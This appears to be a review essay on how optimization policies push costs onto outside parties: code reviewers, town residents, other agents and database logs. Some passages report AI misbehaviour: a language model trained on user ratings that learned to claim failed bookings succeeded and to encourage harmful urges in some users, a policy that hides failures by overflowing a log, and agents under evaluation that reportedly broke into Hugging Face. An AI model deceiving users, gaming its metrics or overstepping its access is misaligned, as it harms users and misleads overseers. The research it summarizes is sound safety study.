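| PRs that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| PRs with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

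That doubling seems to come from dividing all PRs by the number of reviewers, including PRs that no human looked at. After allowing for the fall in human review, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many PRs as before. The median reviewer still commented on only about three PRs a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The number of PRs with no human review rose about ninefold. Reviewers therefore took on part of the extra work, and the company left the rest to software or left it undone.

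Authors also waited longer for their PRs to merge. A study by He and colleagues found that PRs the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other PRs by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of PRs with written comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

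The company measured the load on reviewers directly, but how much of it AI caused is an inference, because He and colleagues had only the company's totals over time and no comparison group. For output, they could compare each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, while simpler methods give average increases of 14% to 42%.

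He and colleagues found no sign that the extra code was breaking things. The share of PRs that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written PRs opened more bug fixes in the following week, but also more new features, and the two increases were nearly the same size. They also call the merge rate stable, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Because the total number of PRs had tripled, the number left unmerged rose about fivefold, and some of those will have taken up reviewers' time too.

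None of these measures would detect code that works today but is hard to change in two years. The study also measured PR counts and waiting times, not hours of work, so nobody can subtract the reviewers' loss from the PR authors' gain. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how many PRs humans review, and how thoroughly, alongside the output target.

### From code to finished software

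In a larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same bottleneck across many projects. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same week could have been misleading, because many non-adopters might have been using AI privately.

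The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output can replace very little human effort. For a single stage that gives equal weight to AI output A and human effort H, the formula would be

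Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When A and H are both 1, Y is also 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Multiplying A by ten instead raises Y by 26%, and increasing A further adds almost nothing because people now limit the output.

This is weaker evidence of displacement than the company study. Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of gains and didn't measure anyone's review time. Code that never ships wastes its author's effort, which is different from moving a cost onto somebody else. If releases now contain more changes than they used to, counting releases also understates what developers finished.

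The number of new apps increased in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps weren't very good or users need time to find them, but the data can't show which.

### Submissions to open-source projects

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. A contributor with an AI agent can produce a plausible change in minutes. The contributor measures success by whether the change is accepted, but the maintainers have to spend time reading it either way.

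Reviewers say this cost has gone up. In a survey with 239 valid responses, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had more PRs to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, including 57.7% who described the increase as moderate or significant. Respondents also complained of low-effort submissions from newcomers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers who do a lot of reviewing. They blamed the increased cost on larger and more numerous PRs, poor quality, pressure to produce, and authors who didn't take responsibility for what they submitted.

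These are self-reports, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The responses can show that many reviewers feel burdened, but not how many hours they lose.

Giving reviewers an AI tool of their own may not help. In the *Level Up!* survey, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) used project records instead of opinions and estimated that adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer raised one measure of maintainers' workload by 14%. In the first month after adoption, people submitted substantially more PRs to these projects than to projects without the tool. Bots also submitted more PRs, and larger ones. A tool that saves time on each PR can still leave maintainers with more work if it attracts enough new PRs.

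Other records show much less displacement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations working on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of their PRs showed traces of AI. The share of other PRs that got a formal human review was still about 80%, as it had been in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. That share might have fallen if the PRs with traces of AI had been using up reviewers' time.

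AI-written PRs typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than other PRs. Weighting by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of prolific contributors probably account for most of it. The review rate for a group the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The main change in these projects may therefore be that a few people merge a lot of unreviewed code, not that maintainers are overwhelmed. However, the review rate doesn't measure how long each review took, and organizations with paid staff may cope better than volunteers.

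Code written with AI could also make more work for the people who change it later. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that looked for this extra work and found none. They also cite research, some of it their own, in which AI tools brought a lasting trade-off between speed and quality.

### Navigation apps and local streets

A navigation app tries to minimize its user's travel time. When a highway is slow, the fastest route may run through a town whose streets were built for local traffic. The detour may save the driver very little time. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists the costs to residents: traffic jams, noise, pollution, danger outside schools, blocked access to hospitals, and road repairs that local authorities have to pay for.

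Kulynych and colleagues modelled when the app Waze would divert highway drivers through two towns. Crossing Leonia, New Jersey, normally takes 4 minutes, so in their model Waze sends drivers through town as soon as the highway takes longer than that. If the highway takes 4 minutes and 10 seconds, each diverted driver saves 10 seconds. In Lieusaint, France, the diversion starts when the highway takes 7 minutes, or when its traffic slows to 16 miles per hour.

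They also calculated how the towns could defend themselves by slowing traffic on selected streets. If Leonia could make trips along those streets take up to 75% longer, Waze wouldn't send drivers through until highway speeds fell to 19 miles per hour. In Lieusaint, the same limit would keep drivers out until highway speeds dropped below 10. The slower streets would also delay residents.

Diverting drivers off the highway can be better overall because it leaves more room for those who stay. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) studied the wider effect by simulating traffic in three cities with different shares of drivers following a navigation app. As the share rose, the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads. The apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but as more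 drivers did, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase.

The simulations give good reason to expect navigation apps to displace costs in heavy traffic. They don't measure how many extra cars an app has put on any real street, or how much the residents lose. It is plausible and widely reported that these apps move costs onto residents, but the size of those costs is inferred from models.

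### A hundred cars trained to smooth traffic

Driving itself can also impose costs on others. On a busy highway, one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and cars further back may stop although nothing is blocking the road. Engineers call this a phantom jam, and the repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed or a set gap behind the car ahead, but its makers designed it mainly for safety and comfort, not for its effect on the traffic behind.

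Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, tried a wider objective on a real highway. In November 2022, they put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Most were Nissan Rogues, and a small computer in each one electronically pressed the cruise-control buttons. A central planner suggested target speeds, using live traffic data and reports from the cars. One controller learned to use those suggestions through reinforcement learning, with the reward

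r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v\*)² − (c₃/n) Σ Eᵢ − c₄ · 1[gap outside limits]

Here a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed and v\* is the speed the planner suggests. Eᵢ is the fuel vehicle i is using, averaged over n vehicles. The last term penalizes the car for getting too close to the one ahead or falling too far behind it, and c₁ to c₄ are weights. The fuel term makes the reward partly shared, because a car can lose reward when other vehicles burn more fuel.

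Most of the work happened in simulation:

1. The researchers recorded people driving on the same highway. For training, they used 60 drives, nearly nine hours in total.
2. In the simulator, a car replayed one of these drives, the learning car followed it, and a line of simulated human drivers followed the learning car.
3. They tested 12 versions of the car's controller with two versions of the speed planner, in stop-and-go waves, at a bottleneck and in free-flowing traffic.
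4. They judged each combination on the fuel economy, throughput and average speed of all the vehicles, compared with traffic made up only of human drivers.

The team therefore used a wide objective for both training and selection. But the training simulator had only one lane, so other drivers could not move into the gap in front of a controlled car, as they could on the real highway.

Along four miles of the highway, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle, not only the 100 in the test. Most studies of displaced costs lack this kind of record. The cameras captured movement but not fuel use, so any figure for the fuel that other drivers saved has to come from a model. The team's model agreed with a more detailed simulator to within 4% on flat roads.

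Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, report that the learned controller smoothed traffic both in simulation and on the road. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the road test covered five morning rush hours in one week and included several controllers, some learned and some based on mathematical models. Each controller had little time on the road, and traffic normally varies from one morning to the next, so the size of the effect is hard to establish.

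The test is evidence that engineers can build a wide objective into real cars, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary cruise control moves a large cost elsewhere. The test also depended on unusual cooperation. A carmaker that sold such a controller would be asking its customers to drive in a way that partly benefits strangers.

### How the choice of cases affects the picture

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, imposing a cost on a party that the evaluation did not count. People investigate events this serious but not a routing policy that has bothered no one, so the known cases will overrepresent harmful ones.

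Studying a larger share of harmful policies than of harmless ones can greatly distort the average. Suppose ten of a hundred deployed policies displace costs worth 20% of their benefit and the other ninety displace none. The true average is 2%. If researchers hear about and study eight of the harmful policies but only four of the harmless ones, their average is 13.3%, more than six times the true figure.

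A similar effect probably applies to the cases here. Leonia drew attention because its residents objected to the traffic. He and colleagues studied a company that paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so they regard its gain in output as an upper bound. Reviewers at a company where AI raised output less would have had less extra work.

Other biases make displacement look smaller. Companies rarely share records that make them look bad, and even the records they share leave out some losses, such as those of residents near a diverted route.

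The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how much cost a typical policy displaces, but they are more useful for predicting where the cost will be high. The simulated navigation apps cut emissions on quiet roads and could raise them on crowded ones. The French job counselling programme displaced other job seekers most where jobs were scarce. At the software company, output per developer doubled while the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests. In each case, the policy increased demand for something that was already scarce or could not expand quickly. A team that can't measure every effect of a new policy can start by looking for similar constraints, such as a review queue that is already growing or a loading dock that is full by 8 a.m.

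## Whose costs count, and how much

A charge, a cap or a shared reward covers only the parties that someone has chosen to count, and the chain of effects has no natural end. Suppose policy A's queries slow database B. An app that reads from B then slows down, its users have to wait, and some of them are late for work. Nobody can follow every such chain, so any system objective needs a boundary and weights for the parties inside it.

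If w is the weight on B's losses, the system objective is 10x − x² − 4wx, and a policy A trained on it chooses a load of (10 − 4w)/2. The load is 5, 4, 3 and 1 for weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. At weights of 2.5 or more, A sends nothing. A weight of 0 puts B outside the boundary, so drawing a boundary is one way of setting weights.

The weight has the same effect as a charge of 4w per unit. Engineers can check a charge by measuring what B loses, but they can't check the weight by measurement because it expresses how much that loss matters.

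### Where to stop counting

Engineers can mistakenly count the same loss twice. B's lower score matters mainly because users wait longer for their data. If engineers subtract 4 per unit for B's score and another 4 for the users' waiting, they have in effect set w to 2. A then sends a load of 1, and the system nets 5 instead of 9.

An engineer who considers small losses one at a time would ignore all of them, even when their total is large. Suppose an outsider also loses 0.2 for each unit of load. Ignoring that outsider keeps the load at 3 when the best load is 2.9, which wastes only 0.01. But with 20 such outsiders, the total loss is 4 per unit, the best load is 1, and ignoring them all wastes 4.

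The boundary also extends over time. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) discusses how far ahead a self-driving car should plan. If the car looks only a moment ahead, it may learn to slam on the brakes at each stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. If it looks miles ahead, it may crawl along to save fuel and provoke road rage. The car's sensors matter too. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) points out that a car with sensors trained only on the road surface shifts a burden onto pedestrians.

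### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves behind

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' prospects to a policy's reward. In their basic setting, one agent finishes its task and then others use the same space. A value function, V, gives the total future reward somebody can expect from a given situation. At every step, the agent receives α₁r₁, where r₁ is its original reward. At the last step, it also receives

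γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here s′ is the situation the agent leaves behind, P(V) is the probability that V is the right value function, and γ discounts later rewards. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is 0, the agent optimizes only its own metric.

The agent doesn't have to know who comes next, because the value functions can stand for several people or for several guesses about one person. Suppose a robot can leave a shared key in two places. The first gives the next person a value of −5 with 95% probability and −50 with 5% probability, an average of −7.25. The second always gives −10. The first place therefore scores higher under the formula.

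The paper also offers several variants:

- The worst-case version uses the lowest V(s′) that has any chance of being right. The robot would choose the second place, even if the chance of −50 were one in a million.
- The losses-only version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The agent gets no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start.
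- Another version gives each agent i its own weight, αᵢ.
- The worst-off version counts only the agent with the lowest weighted expected return.

Alamdari and colleagues compared the first three rules in a grid where agents wanted to play with a doll and lost a point for each step. Under the average rule, the acting agent left the doll closer to most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it left the doll where the furthest agent's walk was as short as possible. Under the losses-only rule, it put the doll back where it had been, because moving it would have hurt one agent.

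Krakovna and colleagues propose a closely related reward for keeping future tasks possible. Without discounting, its simplest version is a special case of this formula in which the value functions describe only what the agent itself could do later. Those value functions are a poor guide when others have different abilities. A robot that can reach a high shelf would lose no reward for leaving the key there, even if other people couldn't reach it.

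### What the weights did in tests

In a grid loosely based on the game Minecraft, two agents each had to make a box. They needed wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, and each step carried a one-point penalty. The first agent learned its policy, and the second followed fixed rules.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
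| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave the least weight to the second agent's points, it kept the key, and the second lost 100 points for failing its task. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to justify returning it. At weights above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which moved 8 points from the first to the second and left the total unchanged.

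Policy A's load shifts with every change in w, but here a wide range of weights produces the same behaviour. Engineers can therefore use a rough weight when a large displaced cost is easy to avoid. The width of that range depends on the 100-point penalty, which the researchers chose.

Giving another agent's losses too much weight can be wasteful. In another test, three agents walked to an exit, and one of them lost 20 points if anybody crossed its garden. With a weight of 0 on the garden's owner, the acting agent took the shortcut through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walked around. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence to prevent the 20-point loss, which would not be worthwhile at equal weights. The fence also forced the third agent to take the long way.

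These environments are very small, and the other agents never adapted to the first one. The formula can also reward an agent for never finishing, because the last step may bring a penalty. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy still finishes if every step gives the agent a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted, and the agent can always reach an end. They don't say how to obtain realistic value functions, and they warn that an agent with wrong ones may do harm while its designers believe it is helping.

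They also acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If B's engineers multiplied all of B's scores by ten, each unit of load would lower B's score by 40, and A would send nothing at a weight of 1. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until the scores are on a common scale.

### People with different values

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the formulas to people who want different things. In its example, a robot chef in a student kitchen should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food.

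Designers can give each group of students its own weight and combine the views within a group by a vote. They can also use a generalized Gini function, which gives more weight to people with lower expected returns. Suppose one plan gives three students expected returns of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 6. The first plan has the higher sum, 21 against 18. With weights of 3 for the lowest return, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the highest, the second plan scores higher, 36 against 33.

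How people are grouped matters as much as the weights. If the few students with allergies vote in the same group as everyone else, they will probably be outvoted.

Another approach is to reward the agent for preserving what others can do. In a test from the 2021 paper, five agents needed a key to collect packages. The acting agent could leave the key in a nearby room open to two of them, in another room open to four, or in a distant common area open to all five. Its extra reward was the share of agents who could reach the key, multiplied by a weight, α₂. It chose the nearby room when α₂ was 1, the second room when α₂ was 5, and the common area only when α₂ was 25. Including the fifth agent required a larger weight because it raised the share only from four fifths to one.

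Counting abilities avoids the problem of scales, since each person either can or can't start a task. But it treats a student who can't make toast like one who can't eat safely, unless somebody adds weights again. The 2024 paper reports no new experiments and presents these methods as possible first steps.

### People outside the objective

The robot chef has some information about who will use the kitchen next. But Kulynych and colleagues warn that a company often knows nothing about people who never use its service, so a home-rental platform could treat every guest fairly and still drive up rents for the neighbours.

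Full knowledge of the harms wouldn't always prevent them. A face-recognition system that works equally well on every skin colour still leaves everyone with less privacy. A company may also lack the money to deal with the harm, or have no reason to try.

Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) add in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that systems benefit from experiments while users and their surroundings bear the risk. If the van-routing policy tries a shortcut past a school, the company learns whether the route is faster, and the children face the extra traffic.

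Kulynych and colleagues therefore propose "protective optimization technologies", tools that let affected people push back without the company's cooperation. Uber drivers who want higher pay have switched the app off and on again to trigger surge prices. A browser tool called AdNauseam clicks on every advert, which makes the data less useful to advertisers. Such tools give people some influence over a system that assigns them a weight of 0. But some need many participants, and they can move the cost again, as when passengers pay the surge prices that drivers trigger.

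Nokhiz and colleagues put the work on the designers instead. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the original objective and whose goals it serves.
2. List everyone else it affects, what they want, and whether they gain or lose.
3. Find out whether the omission came from ignorance, a mistaken assumption or a focus on the short term.
4. Choose a way to put the effect into the objective, such as a cost-benefit estimate, a tax or a limit.
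5. Trace how the effect spreads and feeds back through the rest of the system.
6. Decide where to correct it: in daily operations, in rules, in monitoring or in long-term planning.

In the water-cooler example, the corrected objective adds a cost for each pair of colleagues in different time slots and a benefit for each pair in the same one. With 100 employees, there are 4,950 pairs whose costs and benefits must be estimated.

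The second step, finding everyone affected, is the hardest. Nokhiz and colleagues drew their lists of affected parties from existing research on offices, hiring and marketing, and they acknowledge that finding everyone remains a challenge. A company with a new kind of policy won't have such research to draw on.

### Effects that come back

Some of a policy's outside effects later change its own surroundings. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of feedback. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room is cold uses control feedback. One that learns from past temperatures when to turn the heating on uses behaviour feedback. Exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, occurs when the world outside the model shifts in response to the system. For instance, the occupants may start to dress differently, which changes how they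 use the heating.

Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news recommender rewarded for clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors learn to write clickbait, and the recommender then has worse articles to choose from. Similarly, the town of Leonia responded to traffic from Waze by briefly closing its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. During the closure, any route planner that relied on the old map was wrong.

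In principle, designers could include such effects in the model. But the policy would need to observe enough of the world and plan far enough ahead to predict them, and Gilbert and colleagues doubt this is possible in practice. They propose that designers keep a Reward Report, a document they update as long as the system runs. It records what the system optimizes, whose interests are in and out of scope, which harms the designers monitor but don't include in the reward, and how people can contest a decision. It also lists events that trigger a review, and a changelog records what the designers changed and why.

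The designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, helped with an example report. Its questions include which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation.

A Reward Report doesn't change the reward, so policy A would still send a load of 5. Gilbert and colleagues also don't test whether the reports reduce harm. The reports could still help people outside the boundary. For example, the van company might state in its report that commuters are out of scope, but that it will hold a review if it receives 50 complaints from one street. The earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, proposes that outsiders be able to audit the reports and use them in court, which would make such a promise harder to ignore.

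### When many small gains outweigh a severe loss

Even when an evaluation counts everyone affected, a policy can raise the total score while seriously harming a few people. Suppose a new route gives 1,000 drivers 1 point each and one household loses 600. The total rises by 400. Giving the household's loss a weight of 2 would block the route, but with 10,000 drivers the weight would have to be nearly 17. With enough drivers, no fixed weight would block it.

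The case for adding up gains and losses across people is that almost every useful policy hurts somebody a little, so a rule against all losses would forbid nearly all of them. If the losses fell on different people each time, most people would also gain overall across many decisions. But the same households live beside a busy road year after year, so their losses accumulate.

The variants in *Be Considerate* only partly solve this. The worst-off rule depends on how badly off people are, not on how much the policy has hurt them. If the household falls from 1,000 to 400 while somebody else stays at 100, the rule's result doesn't change. The losses-only rule does better if each value function represents one person, because the drivers' gains then can't cancel the household's loss, although the acting agent's own reward still can. If one value function represents the whole neighbourhood, gains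 and losses inside it cancel before the rule applies. Alamdari and colleagues also concede that an agent might do harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

A floor is more reliable. The designer maximizes the total, but only among choices that leave everyone above a minimum. For a hiring system, Nokhiz and colleagues use a threshold from American employment guidelines, which flag possible bias if a group's hiring rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If the highest rate is 50%, every other group's must be at least 40%. A floor doesn't prevent harm to people who stay above the minimum, and sometimes no choice satisfies it. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a system that allocates unsafe housing can't give everyone a decent home, however fairly it divides the housing.

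A right goes further, because it lets the household refuse no matter how large the total gain is. The household can also sell its consent, as in Coase's bargains, here for any price between 600 and 1,000. Vetoes become a problem when many households hold them. If 50 do, any one of them can hold out for most of the gain.

The same arithmetic supports compensating the losers without giving them a veto. A positive total means the winners could pay the losers in full, if money can make up for the loss, but it doesn't mean they will. Somebody has to identify the household, estimate its loss and send the money. LiRA's shares of responsibility don't do this, since they divide a charge among the agents that cause a cost.

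Nokhiz and colleagues ask how to weigh an hour's delay in road construction against displacing a household, and say their framework doesn't provide an answer. Compensation is a reasonable answer for lost time or higher rent, if the company actually pays it. It can't undo a death on the short cut past the school, so losses of that kind need a limit that applies even when the policy's net benefit is positive.

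## Whether counting effects on others invites manipulation

Penalizing a policy for the losses it causes gives it a reason to reduce those losses, and just as much reason to reduce the number engineers use to measure them. Suppose each unit of policy A's load causes one failure in database B, each failure causes a loss of 4, and engineers subtract 4 from A's reward for every failure that B logs. A can increase its reward by sending fewer queries, or by sending them in bursts that overflow B's log so that some failures go unrecorded. A doesn't need a concept of a log to learn this, because the learning algorithm makes bursts more likely if they lead to smaller penalties.

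| Share of failures logged | Load A chooses | A's reward | Actual system objective G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 0% | 5 | 25 | 5 |

An engineer who calculated G from the log would see it rise from 9 to 25, although the true value would fall to 5. If the engineers had trained A on its own metric, A would also have chosen a load of 5, but the log would still show the failures. A penalty that A can evade may therefore leave the system no better off and its engineers less informed.

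A policy can also score better by changing which people it affects, or what they want. If the van company penalized its routing policy for each complaint, the policy could improve its score by using streets where residents rarely complain. A recommender rewarded for user satisfaction could find what users like, or shift their tastes towards something easier to supply.

A policy scored only on its own metric still has an incentive to manipulate people when they produce that metric. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that rewards often depend on what people do, so a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them. Counting effects on more parties gives a policy more people and more measurements to influence. But whether a policy acts on the incentive depends on what it learns in training.

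### Failures that users couldn't see

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a case much like the database log. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to please simulated users. In one setting, a user asked it to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Training worked as follows:

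1. The model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated its answers.
2. The researchers labelled especially well-rated conversations as positive examples and especially badly rated ones as negative examples.
3. They trained the model to make the positive examples more likely and the negative ones less likely.
4. They repeated the process with the new model until the ratings stopped rising.

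Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to raise doubts about the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. The test shows that concealment is easy to learn, but not whether a model would hide an error it could fix, because the tool failed whatever the model did. Across the study's four settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training.

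In another setting, users told the model about urges to do things such as use drugs or commit violence. Most rated sensible advice highly, but 2% gave better ratings when the model encouraged them to act on the urges. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The average user's experience would hardly have changed.

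These users were all simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how many real people would reward such answers. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough for a model to learn to give them, because it can respond differently to those users.

### Incentives that selection can reveal

A policy may have an incentive to change people but never act on it because its training doesn't let it learn from the later effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive hidden. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. But if it learns only from the next click, it won't learn to do this.

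They tested whether such incentives stay hidden in a game where an agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows its reward.

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers set the learning algorithm to maximise only the current reward, so the agent should always defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it represents giving up reward now to change the situation the agent will face later.

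Agents trained with an ordinary algorithm almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several agents at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but the selection step favoured those whose earlier actions had put them in a better position.

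Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without a selection step, so selection wasn't the only cause. In those runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated it had usually just cooperated, and when it defected it had usually just defected. This made cooperating look better for the present reward than it was.

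Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Each time it showed a type of user a topic at the top of the page, that type of user became more interested in the topic. Users also came back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how much real readers change.

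A company could reproduce the selection step unintentionally. Suppose it trains versions of a recommender on immediate clicks, but each month keeps the version with the best figures. If each version has served its own group of users, the one it keeps may be the one that changed its users most.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the agents through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's earlier actions went to another. This worked well in the small tests, although agents in one setting still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well for the news recommender.

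### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change how the reward is calculated. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Two examples are a person's political beliefs and a performance measure that a different agent relies on. The second is similar to B's log.

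The method removes the reward an agent would get by influencing the delicate part:

1. Designers draw a diagram of what affects what, from the agent's actions to its reward. They mark which parts of the environment are delicate.
2. They choose a default for how the delicate part would develop without the agent's influence. They can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how that part normally changes, or hold it at its current value.
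3. For each action the agent might take, they calculate the reward with everything else responding to the action but the delicate part following the default.
4. They train the agent on this reward.

Ordinary training maximizes U(a, Zₐ), where a is the agent's action, Z is the delicate part and Zₐ is what Z becomes after a. The path-specific objective is instead U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is what Z would become after the default action ā. The agent can still observe the real Z and respond to it, but it gets no credit for changing Z.

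In the paper's main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long route and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing by itself but clears the way.

An ordinary agent barges the person aside and collects 10 points. The path-specific objective calculates reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Barging therefore doesn't make the short way worth anything, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1 point. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the calculation starts from that new position and the agent takes the short way.

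The researchers also tested an agent that took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push. An ordinary agent without random actions scored 10 before the penalty and −1 after it.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues then tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 recommenders. They marked users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may try to earn loyalty by being good. They ran each version with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps per run, with selection every 10 steps.

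The researchers changed the score used to decide which recommenders to copy. One version was calculated as if users still had their original interests. Another used the interests users would have developed under random recommendations, and a third was calculated as if each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly over time.

All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts without noticeably lowering accuracy. The one based on random recommendations did slightly better. Each version added less than 15% to the training time. Rotating the recommenders slowed the drift at first but produced more of it by the end.

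Users' interests still drifted under all three versions. Even random recommendations changed them, because people in this simulation always become more interested in whatever they see. Loyalty also shifted about as fast as before, which the researchers intended. A designer worried about a recommender driving away some users would have to mark loyalty as delicate too.

### What happens to harm along the cut path

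Cutting a path removes the reason to manipulate whatever lies along it, but also the reason to protect it. The effect on policy A depends on where engineers make the cut. Suppose they mark as delicate only the share of failures that B logs, and calculate the charge as if B logged every failure. A's reward is then 6x − x², whatever happens to the log, and A chooses a load of 3. If they instead mark B's whole condition as delicate, the calculation treats B's loss as a constant. A's reward is then 10x − x² minus that constant, and A returns to a load of 5.

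The same gap exists in the barging example. Suppose the long way is so narrow that an agent walking quickly would knock another person into the water. If the designers have marked that person's position as delicate, the agent loses nothing by knocking them in, so it has no reason to slow down.

Farquhar and colleagues recognize this problem and say the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to damage it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when handled at random.

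This condition is reasonable for a log on a separate machine, but most of the displaced costs in this debate don't meet it. The van policy doesn't gain from the warehouse's overtime, and A doesn't gain from B's failures, because both are side effects of pursuing something else. If ordinary optimization already harms the warehouse, the warehouse isn't stable, and making the policy ignore it wouldn't reduce the overtime.

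It is also hard to know whether people's beliefs are stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many sides. But they also describe a case where the articles a person finds most interesting are the ones that would radicalize them. A recommender that selected articles only for interest would radicalize that person without being rewarded for it. They connect this to Armstrong and Gorman's criticism, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), that an agent may systematically influence something closely tied to its reward even after designers remove the direct incentive.

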